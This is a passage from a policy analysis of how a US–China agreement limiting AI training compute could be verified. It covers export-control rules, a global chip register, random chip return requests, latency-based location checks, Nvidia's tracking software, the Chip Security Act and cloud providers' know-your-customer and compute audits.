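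The rule took effect without the usual public consultation beforehand, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The agency does not seem to have changed the rule as of early December. Trump has also talked about restricting American companies' own data centres abroad, but it is unclear what he has in mind.

### What a US–China agreement could reuse

Several of the rule's definitions would be useful in an agreement. Any limit on rented computing power needs a way to decide which company is behind a subsidiary, when two sites count as one, and what happens when a chip changes users without moving. The rule answers each of these questions, and by 2027 lawyers and operators will have found many of the weak points in its answers.

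The threshold would have to account for time. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 460 million TPP-days, where one TPP-day is one unit of TPP used for one day. An agreement could require providers to report each customer's total TPP-days, and could trigger an inspection well before that total reached the limit. The authorities would still have to add up figures from different providers to catch a customer that split its work between them.

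Other parts would need to apply to both countries:

- **The companies.** The rule limits Chinese companies and exempts American ones from some of its requirements. Under an agreement, an American developer that rented chips in Malaysia would have to be as visible to China as a Chinese developer was to the United States.
- **The reports.** Both governments, or a body that both trusted, would have to receive them. The monthly reports on American companies' chips would be especially interesting to Beijing, which now has no right to see them.
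- **The chips.** China would have to apply similar duties to companies that export or rent out Chinese chips.
- **The decisions.** BIS can refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security and foreign policy. An agreement would need narrower grounds, based on the training limit.

The last change may be the hardest for the US government to accept. A Chinese company that reveals a large rental now risks losing it, even if the work would comply with any likely limit on training. It would be more willing to report the rental truthfully if it could keep using the chips afterwards. But the November rule exists because the US government doesn't want Chinese companies to have large numbers of these chips at all.

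Avellar and Grunewald argue that export enforcement is a good chance to test methods for a later agreement. That seems right for practical questions, such as whether an auditor can trace a customer's ownership or an operator can measure each tenant's computing power. But an American trial would not show whether China could rely on the results, because a Chinese verifier would need to be able to repeat the checks or take part in them.

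## Could a shared register account for chips in every country?

A chip register would list every AI chip by serial number and record its owner and location until the chip is destroyed. It could track new chips in any country, because very few companies can make them. It would work much less well for the millions of chips sold before it started.

No government or international body seems to keep a register of chips in every country. The monthly reports BIS will receive under the November rule come closest, but they cover only American companies in five countries and do not have to include serial numbers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rate a register of chip owners and locations as highly feasible and think it would take less than a year. Scher later led the work on the draft agreement with the 10^24 FLOP limit.

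### The life of a registered chip

In Scher and Thiergart's version, data-centre operators register the chips they hold, and whoever transfers a chip updates its entry. Koopmanschap and Barten would start earlier, in the factory, and follow each new chip through testing and packaging to its installation. At the other end of a chip's life, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, list the verified retirement of old chips among the hard problems of controlling AI hardware. A complete register would need six kinds of entry:

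| Event | What the register records | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Number of chips made, including faulty ones | The factory's production data |
| Packaging | The finished chip's serial number | Deliveries from memory makers |
| Sale | Buyer and destination | Invoices and shipping papers |
| Installation | Building and operator | A visit to the building |
| Transfer | New owner or new building | Matching reports from both sides |
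| Destruction | Serial number and date | A witness, or the remains |

A factory prints many chips at once on a disc of silicon, and some of them don't work. The factory would have to record the faulty chips too, or someone could remove working chips by passing them off as scrap. Packaging then joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory. This is a sensible point to give the chip its permanent identity, because it isn't a complete AI chip until then.

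After each sale, the seller would report shipping the chip and the buyer would report receiving it. The register could then flag any chip that was reported as shipped but never as received. This would not have caught the scheme alleged in the Super Micro case, in which Company-1 took delivery of the servers and then sent them on to China. A register that relies on buyers' reports also needs another way to check that buyers still have the chips.

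Inspectors would also need proof that a chip had been destroyed, because breakage would be an easy excuse for a missing chip. A study cited by Avellar and Grunewald found that an American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 Nvidia chips each year. That is only about five chips a year, so the rate is uncertain. At that rate, 20 million chips would need 90,000 replacements a year, and inspectors would need to know what happened to the old ones.

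### Why new chips are easier to follow

TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the type of packaging that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten say no other company offers this packaging at a comparable scale or with as few defects. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors at these sites could record a chip before anyone decides which country to send it to.

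The three companies that make high-bandwidth memory provide a second count of chips. If they had delivered enough memory for 1 million chips but the packaging plants reported only 950,000, inspectors would ask what had happened to the remaining memory. Several companies would have to report matching false figures to falsify the total.

Once a chip leaves for a country outside the agreement, the register depends on the new owner's cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that members normally refuse to transfer chips outside the monitored system. A looser agreement could let non-parties buy chips on the condition that they accept checks.

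Even the register's first entries would require help from third countries. Two of the three memory makers are South Korean, and most of TSMC's advanced factories are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Taiwan's government would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors into its most valuable industry, so China might have to rely on inspectors from another country.

The register would also have to cover factories in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the main source of China's AI computing power, at least on paper. A register built only on TSMC's records could therefore miss much of China's new supply.

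A secret chip factory is less of a worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory capable of making frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build covertly. Scher and Thiergart expect that tracking lithography machines could prevent secret production for years.

### Working out what is missing

The register's central calculation is a simple balance:

**Opening stock + production − verified destruction − chips located = unaccounted chips**

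Suppose owners declare 100,000 chips when the register opens, and factories make 20,000 more in the first year. Witnesses confirm that 500 were destroyed, and inspectors locate 118,000. That leaves 1,500 unaccounted for. They could be in a smuggler's warehouse, in transit or thrown away, and inspectors couldn't tell which from the totals alone.

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's worldwide estimates, which put the total at 20.2 million H100e, though Koopmanschap and Barten call these "chips". Of the total, 15.7 million can be traced to a named company, and 15% are in facilities that Epoch has identified. The figures evidently refer to the end of 2025, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives cumulative sales of about 20 million H100e at that date.

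| Test | Passes (million H100e) | Left over (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI has identified the facility | 3.0 | 17.2 |
| Epoch AI has named the owner | 15.7 | 4.5 |

The balance requires a count of located chips, so the first row is the relevant one. By that measure, public sources don't account for 85% of the world's AI computing power. Most of that 85% is probably in ordinary data centres, because Epoch looked only for very large sites.

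The second row is more encouraging, but "traced" overstates what Epoch AI did. Nvidia says its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' investment spending, then works out how many chips each probably bought. Nobody followed individual chips, so the estimate could be right about a company's total without helping an inspector find any of them.

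Of the 4.5 million H100e left over in the second row, 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies, which Epoch AI counts as a group. The other 3.36 million belong to a mix of owners that Epoch lists as smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories and businesses that run their own chips. Smuggled chips are presumably among these 3.36 million, since Nvidia sold them and the Chinese figure excludes them.

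Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. But the bound holds only if the named owners aren't hiding any chips. A large company with a million declared chips could move 10,000 of them to an unlisted building, and they would still count as traced in a calculation based on its purchases.

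The register would also have to account for chips that have been sold but not yet installed. Epoch estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months after the sale, and about 12 million if it takes six. Between 4 and 8 million H100e may therefore have been in boxes, on ships or in half-finished data centres. Most of these shipments were legitimate, but smugglers find it easiest to divert chips at this stage. The register would need a separate "in transit" entry with a deadline for each delivery.

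### How accurate must it be?

A 1% error in the 20.2 million H100e would be about 202,000 H100e, roughly 270 times the 750 H100s that bring a data centre under the November rule. At 40% utilisation, 202,000 H100e could finish a 10^24 FLOP run in less than four hours.

Public estimates have errors far larger than 1%. In April, Epoch AI (2026) corrected a mistake about Oracle's chips that amounted to about 5% of the world total. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its 90% ranges span a factor of about two. This is precise enough to compare Google with Microsoft, but a verifier needs factory counts.

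A thousand H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in 29 days, and they are about one in 20,000 of the world total. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would leave more room for error, because a cheat willing to wait a year would need about 8,000 H100e, or one in 2,500. Any realistic register will have some errors on this scale, from mistyped serial numbers to broken chips that nobody reported. Inspectors would have to check who held the missing chips and whether they disappeared together, because a thousand losses scattered among hundreds of owners are less worrying than a thousand from one warehouse.

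Epoch estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and it expected similar growth in 2026. If that happened, the total is now around 60 million H100e, and a 1% error would be 600,000 H100e.

### The chips already sold

For chips already in use, the register would have to begin with declarations. Scher and Thiergart propose that countries report which data centres hold AI chips and how many each has, and that inspectors then look for a random sample of those chips. They expect this to be difficult at first, because millions of chips are in use and nobody has tracked them centrally.

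A few companies could fill most of the register within months by declaring their chips, because ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled and rented chips.

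Those declarations would still have to list the country each chip is in. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't track this, and American companies often build data centres abroad, so the published figures don't show how much computing power is in third countries. They also don't show who is using it, because Epoch attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them.

The remaining chips would be the hardest to register. A small cloud company in a non-party country has no duty to declare its chips, and a buyer of smuggled chips has a good reason not to. Sales records would help find the cloud company's chips, because the manufacturer or a distributor should know who bought them. Registering smuggled chips would require searches, or an amnesty that made it safe to declare them.

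A register that opened early would have fewer existing chips to account for. If the world's stock of computing power tripled again in the register's first year, two-thirds of it would be in chips registered at the factory. If it tripled again in the second year, the share would be almost 90%. Older chips would still matter, because even a small fraction of them could exceed a low training limit, but they would become slower than newer chips and start to wear out. The United States and China could start recording new chips before they agreed on any limit. Each year of delay would add tens of millions of H100 equivalents to the stock that needs declarations.

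### Tracing chips through documents

An auditor can test entries in the register by picking serial numbers at random, asking for the chips' sales contracts, shipping documents and warehouse records, and checking that the names, quantities and dates agree. Avellar and Grunewald compare this to how certification schemes trace sustainable commodities from one company to the next.

They rate this method's effectiveness as low. Nvidia sells some chips directly to their users, but many pass through server makers, a few large distributors and many more resellers. Tracking every chip through all of these companies would be impractical. Forged papers are also a problem, as the false leases in the Super Micro case suggest. Papers held by unrelated companies are harder to forge consistently, so an auditor should get the shipping records from the carrier rather than the buyer.

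Legal authority also weakens along this chain. BIS can demand records from an American exporter. It can also penalise a foreign reseller, because the US asserts jurisdiction over the goods after export, but it can't inspect the reseller's records in Kuala Lumpur on its own authority. Avellar and Grunewald think that tracing chips owned by foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation from those companies' governments. China would have even less authority over a Malaysian company that had bought American chips.

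A contract could partly replace that authority. Nvidia could sell only to buyers who agreed to keep records, show them to an auditor and require the same of anyone they resold the chips to. A company that refused would lose its supply of new chips, though that threat would do little to deter a front company set up to place one big order.

### Asking for a chip back

Avellar and Grunewald suggest a more direct test called the random return request. BIS would pick a serial number from a register and tell the owner to send that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, typically within 24 to 48 hours. Staff would examine the chip and return it. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

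The owner would lose the use of one chip for a few days, and BIS could lend a replacement from a reserve. Data centres already swap faulty chips, so a few extra removals should not disrupt them much. Nobody yet uses the method to enforce export controls, but Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective. They suggest starting in places with a high risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

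The test works best on a single owner. Suppose a company has registered 2,000 chips and secretly sent 750 of them to China. A verifier making seven random requests would have a 96% chance of picking at least one missing chip. If 1,000 chips were missing among 20 million worldwide, the verifier would need about 60,000 requests for a similar chance, so it would do better to concentrate on owners who already look suspicious.

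A smuggler could try to meet the 48-hour deadline by flying the chip back. The flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes only about four hours, so the deadline may be too generous, though the chip would still have to clear customs in both countries. Avellar and Grunewald would require an established courier such as FedEx or DHL, whose records show where a parcel started, but this helps only if the smuggler posts the chip from China. Asking for 20 chips at once would make it much harder to get them back in time.

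The owner might also send a different chip with the right sticker on it, since stickers are easy to move with a hair dryer. Staff should therefore switch the chip on and use attestation, in which the chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Copying a well-protected key is much harder than moving a sticker.

A big advantage of return requests in third countries is that no foreign inspector has to enter a data centre. The host state would only have to let its companies take part. If it forbade them to, neither the United States nor China could compel an owner to send anything, and their main leverage would again be the supply of new chips.

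Under a US–China agreement, the chips could be tested at a laboratory that both sides could attend. A US embassy would be a poor place for the test, because China would have to trust what American staff reported. Each government could also contribute half of a random number used to select the chips, so that neither could steer the selection away from its friends.

No number of requests would reveal a chip that was never in the register, and a rented chip would pass every time.

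### Who would keep the register?

Avellar and Grunewald would have BIS keep the register. That makes sense for export controls, but Beijing would have little reason to believe a list kept by an agency whose job is to keep advanced chips out of China. If each country kept its own register, each would have the same reason to doubt the other's. An international body could hold a single register, as Scher and Thiergart's central regulator would, but the register would still depend on entries from companies and governments.

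Beijing would have the most reason to believe American entries if they matched records from elsewhere. If Nvidia under-reported its production, its figures would not match those of TSMC in Taiwan and the memory makers in South Korea. Beijing might suspect these companies of helping to falsify the figures, since they depend on American customers and technology, but a false total would still require many people in several countries to keep quiet.

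The United States would have a harder time checking Chinese entries in the register. As China makes more of its own chips, a chip's designer, manufacturer and owner may all be under one government that could order them to report the same false number. The United States would probably insist on permanent inspectors in Chinese factories, and China could then demand the same at American ones.

Both governments would also worry about what the register revealed. Companies treat their chip purchases as commercial secrets, and a list of chip locations could have military uses. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rival states may sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. A government that feared such sabotage would be reluctant to tell its rival where its chips are.

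Encryption could reduce the problem. Each government could hand over a digital fingerprint of its whole list, and the list would no longer match the fingerprint if anyone altered an entry. The government would then reveal only the entries the other side picked for inspection. This would stop a government from rewriting its list after learning where the inspectors were going, but not from leaving chips off the list in the first place.

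Scher and Thiergart would deal with omissions from the register mainly by securing the supply chain. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites and AI chips are easy to hide among other computers. Because they imagine a cheating government that would spend billions of dollars, they think inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small data centres.

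*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the think tank RAND, places less weight on any single record. Its system must establish four things, one of which is that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. The paper describes six separate kinds of evidence that could support this. Three come from the hardware, and the others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat would look for the weakest of the four checks, so perfect monitoring of declared chips would achieve little if hidden ones were easy to keep.

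The two proposals also assume different scales. Baker and colleagues aim to catch the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months. At 40% utilisation, 5,000 H100s running for three months would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 16 times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The system proposed by Baker and colleagues could therefore tolerate more missing chips, but it might not catch a month-long run on 1,000 smuggled H100s.

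For chips in third countries, a register and whistleblowers would work better together than either would alone. Factory records would show how many chips had gone to a country and who first bought them, even if its government refused to help. After the first sale, a warehouse worker who saw the servers leave might be able to report more than the register shows. But a whistleblower would need the host state's protection or a safe way to leave, and an agreement between only the US and China could not guarantee that protection.

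Avellar and Grunewald write that the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspections of particular declared facilities in its early years, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the 1990s. The agency then began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear activities. A chip verifier could do the same by comparing the register with electricity use, company accounts and the AI models that a country's developers release.

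## Can a chip's location be checked from a distance?

A trusted computer at a known location can show that a chip is nearby by timing the chip's response. If a chip responds to a computer in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, the chip can't be in China. The method works less well near China's borders, and it works only if the chip is switched on, connected to a network and able to prove its identity.

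### Timing a reply

Computers called landmark servers do the timing. A landmark sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and the chip signs it with its secret attestation key and sends it back. Without the signature, any computer in Singapore could answer for a chip that had left. Because nobody can know the number in advance, the owner can't use a reply recorded earlier.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of round trip allows a distance of at most 100 km:

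**Greatest distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds**

| Reply to a landmark in Singapore | Greatest distance | Some places within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | Johor Bahru |
| 3 ms | 300 km | Most of Johor, part of Sumatra |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | Bangkok, the southern tip of Hainan |

Hainan, a Chinese island province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds over fibre. Radio and laser links through the air can be faster, so a cautious verifier would allow 150 km of distance per millisecond of reply time. A 3-millisecond reply would then place the chip within 450 km of Singapore, and a reply from Hainan would still take about 13 milliseconds.

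Real replies take longer than these minimums because cables don't run straight, network equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to sign. A chip in the same city as the landmark might take 2 milliseconds to answer, and the verifier could conclude only that it was within 200 km.

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite navigation is a weaker option because GPS signals are easier to fake and often can't get through a data centre's walls.

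Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, as cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Singapore or Hainan, but not which of two neighbouring Johor data centres it is in. A register listing each chip's building would still need site visits to confirm its entries.

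### Border sites and slow replies

Hanoi is about 140 km from the nearest point on the Chinese border. A landmark there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, or within 0.9 milliseconds at the more cautious speed. A 3-millisecond reply is enough to rule out China from Singapore, but from Hanoi the chip could still be in a good part of the Chinese region of Guangxi. This matters in practice because C4ADS found diverted shipments passing through Vietnam, among other countries.

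A verifier could narrow down the chip's location by putting a landmark very close to the data centre, or by using several landmarks and finding where the circles around them overlap. But even a small network delay makes the circles much larger relative to the distance to the border.

A slow reply doesn't show where a chip is. If a chip registered in Singapore takes 25 milliseconds to answer, it could be anywhere within 2,500 km, which includes both Hainan and Singapore. A chip still in Singapore could answer that slowly if the network was busy or the signal took a long detour. The verifier should repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, because congestion can only add time. If a chip that used to answer in 3 milliseconds never again answers in under 20, an inspector has a good reason to visit but no proof of a violation.

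The check is therefore most useful to an honest owner. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that the check would give chip owners a cheap way to show they still have their chips. They also think reliable location reports could let companies keep selling to third countries that might otherwise face wider export controls.

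### Nvidia's software

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the method has already worked on Nvidia's H100, but they give no details of the test. They cite *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which estimates that developing the firmware, the software built into the chip, would cost less than $1 million and a network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The annual cost is about the price of one to four of the 32 racks that Indosat bought for INF Tech to use, so cost is not a serious obstacle.

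Nvidia introduced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. Its use was optional, which Tom's Hardware pointed out limited its value against smugglers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. These companies would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, but Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start.

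Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all were Blackwells, they would equal about 250,000 H100e, little more than 1% of the world's total at the end of 2025.

A small program that an operator installs on its servers sends Nvidia data on the chips' temperature, power use and workload. Nvidia has published the program's code and describes it as read-only, meaning it can't change how a server is set up. The service also checks signed measurements from each chip, daily or on request, to confirm that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered. The software uses data from the servers and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

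However, attestation in Fleet Intelligence works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. An operator can use the software to monitor its H100s and H200s, but those chips can't prove their identity through it. The H100 prototype suggests Nvidia could add attestation for them, although it is unclear how secure this would be.

Resellers may readily accept the software if it helps them obtain chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American computer company with a base in Malaysia, said his firm would adopt it if that helped customers there get approval. But the requirement covers only neoclouds, so it may not apply to a national telecoms company like Indosat or a business that runs its own chips.

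### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require a safeguard against diversion for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The sponsors needed no other approval to attach it, according to people who spoke to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

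The Act is not yet law. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century, and President Trump has to sign it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects him to sign the bill with almost anything in it because he wants the military funding, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

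Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relayed a congressional press release that presented location verification as a requirement of the bill. But the Commerce Department could also accept inspections or companies' own statements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The department would have up to a year to impose a requirement. The Act could therefore take full effect without any chip's location being checked remotely.

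Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal experience, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March text calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming has time to prepare, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did.

There is now less dispute about whether tracking is technically possible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Its November announcement makes his account easier to believe. But the software may not work against a government that wants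 to cheat, even if it works with a cooperative cloud company.

### What the check can miss

A boxed chip is switched off and can't reply to a landmark, so diversion in transit or from a warehouse would go unnoticed at first. Neither the dummy servers in Company-1's storage sites nor real servers that were switched off could have signed a reply, so a missing reply would not have told them apart. Chips in Megaspeed's warehouses could not have replied either, whatever the company planned to do with them.

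The register described earlier could help by listing each chip's expected location and the deadline for its first response, so inspectors could visit if it did not respond. Owners would still sometimes have good reasons to keep chips offline, such as repairs or security rules that bar sensitive systems from outside networks.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone who controls part of the network or a landmark server may be able to falsify the results. They suggest adding more landmarks near high-risk countries and checking replies against registered locations. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, write that an adversary with physical access to a chip might also be able to extract its secret key. They propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead. Their method was up to 100% accurate, but only in small tests.

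Most dealers who resell a few servers probably could not carry out these attacks, but a government with skilled engineers and control over networks might be able to. Location checks are therefore likely to work better against commercial smuggling than against the state-backed cheating that a US–China agreement would also have to detect.

### Why China objects to tracking

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" security risks in its H20 chip. Two weeks earlier, the US government had agreed to let Nvidia resume selling the H20 in China. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risks and provide documents. In August, a social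 media account linked to China's state broadcaster also called the H20 unsafe.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator does not seem to have published technical evidence of any. When Nvidia presented its location software that December, it again said there was no "kill switch", according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*.

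The objection is weak for the H20 but stronger for future chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's proposal says regulators might one day remotely lock chips in restricted places, and O'Gara and colleagues also discuss deactivating diverted chips. ZDNet Korea reports that the Chip Security Act does not require a remote shut-off, but a later law could. A Chinese company that depended on chips with a remote shut-off could lose its computing power because of a political dispute, even if it had complied with every limit on training.

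Beijing also has a simpler reason to object. At present, location checks would mainly help the United States find chips it doesn't want Chinese companies to have.

### What both sides and the host might accept

Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The safest design for location checks would leave out remote shutdown. A missing chip would lead to an inspection, and the chip would keep working until the two governments had settled what had happened.

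Nvidia's current service would be a poor basis for US–China verification because the results go through an American company and support audits by an American agency. The United States and China could each run a landmark in Singapore, and every registered chip there would respond to both. Neither government would then have to trust the other's clock, though both would still have to trust the keys, which the manufacturer controls. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for features built into chips. China would want to examine how Nvidia creates and protects its keys, and the United States would want the same access to Huawei.

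The service should also collect as little data as possible. Fleet Intelligence records how hard chips are working, which a Chinese tenant might not want Nvidia to know. A landmark needs only the chip's identity, its signature and the time of the reply. It could report only whether the chip had passed, to keep the location of data centres private.

After the Shanghai rack turned out to have come through Malaysia, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, urged Nvidia to disclose which companies were buying its chips, according to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Malaysia would have more reason to support a location service if its own officials received the results and could investigate missing chips. It might be much less willing to host landmarks if the reports went only to Washington and Beijing.

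### The user stays hidden

A location check can show where a chip is, but not who is using it. The 2,300 chips that INF Tech uses in Jakarta could pass a check every day because they are where Indosat installed them. Congress is dealing with remote access in a separate bill, the AI Overwatch Act, which Scott also agreed to attach to the defence package.

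## Can a cloud provider tell who is using its chips, and for what?

A cloud provider knows which company signed its contract and how many chips that company rents. It can often find out who owns the company, and it can usually tell from its records whether the chips are training a model or running one, unless the customer disguises the work. It can't see what the same customer rents from other providers, which is a serious gap for an agreement that limits the size of training runs.

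### What a provider's records show

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers help enforce AI rules the way banks help enforce money-laundering rules, by keeping records, verifying who their customers are and refusing service to those who break the rules. Providers already collect much of the necessary data to bill customers and manage their machines.

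| Question | Evidence the provider can get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed the contract? | Company registration, bank details | The company may exist only to sign |
| Who ultimately benefits? | Ownership records, source of payments, where users log in | Owners can hide behind other people or companies |
| What are the chips doing? | Hours of use, power, network traffic | The customer can disguise the work |

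Enforcing an agreement would require all of this information. Investigators need to know which company signed the rental contract because that is the company they can question or penalise. They need to know its ultimate owner so they can add up what one developer has rented through several subsidiaries. They also need to know what the chips are used for, because inference would not count towards a limit on training.

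### Checking the customer

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make cloud providers check their largest customers and report the risky ones. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for similar checks on foreign customers, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The November 2026 rule makes chip suppliers ask about a data centre's customers.

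Avellar and Grunewald set out the steps of a thorough KYC check. They wrote them for companies that export chips, but a cloud provider could follow them too:

1. Collect the customer's legal name, registration number, executives, parent companies and ultimate owners, with the share each owner holds. Ask what the customer will use the chips for, and where.
2. Compare the names with US blacklists, using software that traces links between companies.
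3. Sign a form that says who owns the customer and how the provider resolved any warning signs, and send it to BIS.

They rate the check's effectiveness as medium, meaning it gives real assurance but a sophisticated actor could evade it. The ratings are their own judgements, not test results. The software can find only links that are in its database. Because the check takes place before the sale, a provider would have to repeat it whenever the customer changed owners or passed its lease to another company.

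Under a US–China agreement, the blacklists would matter less, because a company on the US Entity List might be complying fully with the training limit. The provider would mainly need to identify the company's ultimate owner rather than turn the company away.

An independent auditor can examine whether a company really made these checks. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, BIS would also compare the forms with export licences and shipping records, and look for large customers with no form. They rate this as medium as well. Renting a chip creates no shipping record, so an auditor would have to use the cloud provider's billing records instead.

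Another check compares a customer's stated plans with its known business. An auditor with local expertise would read the customer's filings and accounts, and might ask why a small biology laboratory needed thousands of chips. Avellar and Grunewald give this check a low rating because an evader could set up or buy a company with a suitable business. The check would be even less useful for verifying a training limit, because an AI developer has an obvious reason to rent many chips whether the training run is permitted or banned.

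### Measuring how much a customer used

A capacity audit checks how much computing power a provider has supplied to each customer. Avellar and Grunewald would have providers calculate it from their usage logs and bills:

**Total FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips**

At 40% utilisation, 400 H100s running for 30 days would perform about 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The provider would add up the computation from all the customer's jobs, compare the result with the hours it had billed, and report the total twice a year. Nobody yet uses such audits to enforce export controls. Avellar and Grunewald rate them as medium.

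The provider may not know the chips' utilisation or whether the customer used 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, the same rental would come to just over 10^24 FLOP, enough to break the ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Providers could avoid this problem by reporting the type of chip and the number of chip-hours (one chip used for one hour), which the verifier could convert into the TPP-days suggested earlier.

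A dishonest provider could leave a customer out of its records. An auditor could catch this by counting the chips in the building and comparing the chip-hours they could supply with the chip-hours the provider can account for. Suppose a provider has 2,000 chips, which could supply 1.44 million chip-hours in 30 days. If bills, the provider's own work and confirmed idle time account for only 1.15 million, the missing 290,000 equal about 400 chips running all month. Scher and Thiergart call this approach compute accounting. It aims to show that too few chip-hours are unexplained for anyone to have broken the rules.

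### One customer, three providers

Suppose a developer wants to train a model that breaks the 10^24 FLOP limit. It rents 400 H100s for 30 days from each of three providers, and a different subsidiary signs each contract.

| Provider's country | Customer on the contract | Chips | Aggregate TPP | FLOP in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Malaysian subsidiary | 400 | 6.4 million | 4.1 × 10^23 |
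| Indonesia | Indonesian subsidiary | 400 | 6.4 million | 4.1 × 10^23 |
| Japan | Japanese subsidiary | 400 | 6.4 million | 4.1 × 10^23 |
| **All three** | **One parent company** | **1,200** | **19.2 million** | **1.2 × 10^24** |

All three providers could be honest and still miss the violation. Each would see a rental below the 12 million TPP at which the November rule requires a licence, and a run well below the 10^24 FLOP limit. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require approval for each part, but officials would see three ordinary applications from three companies.

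The training would have to work across three countries, which is less of an obstacle than it used to be. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet at separate sites that combined their results only once every 38 minutes. A provider might notice large transfers to two other data centres, but it would struggle to tell what they were for without information from the other providers. According to the paper, it is uncertain how likely anyone is to split a run this way.

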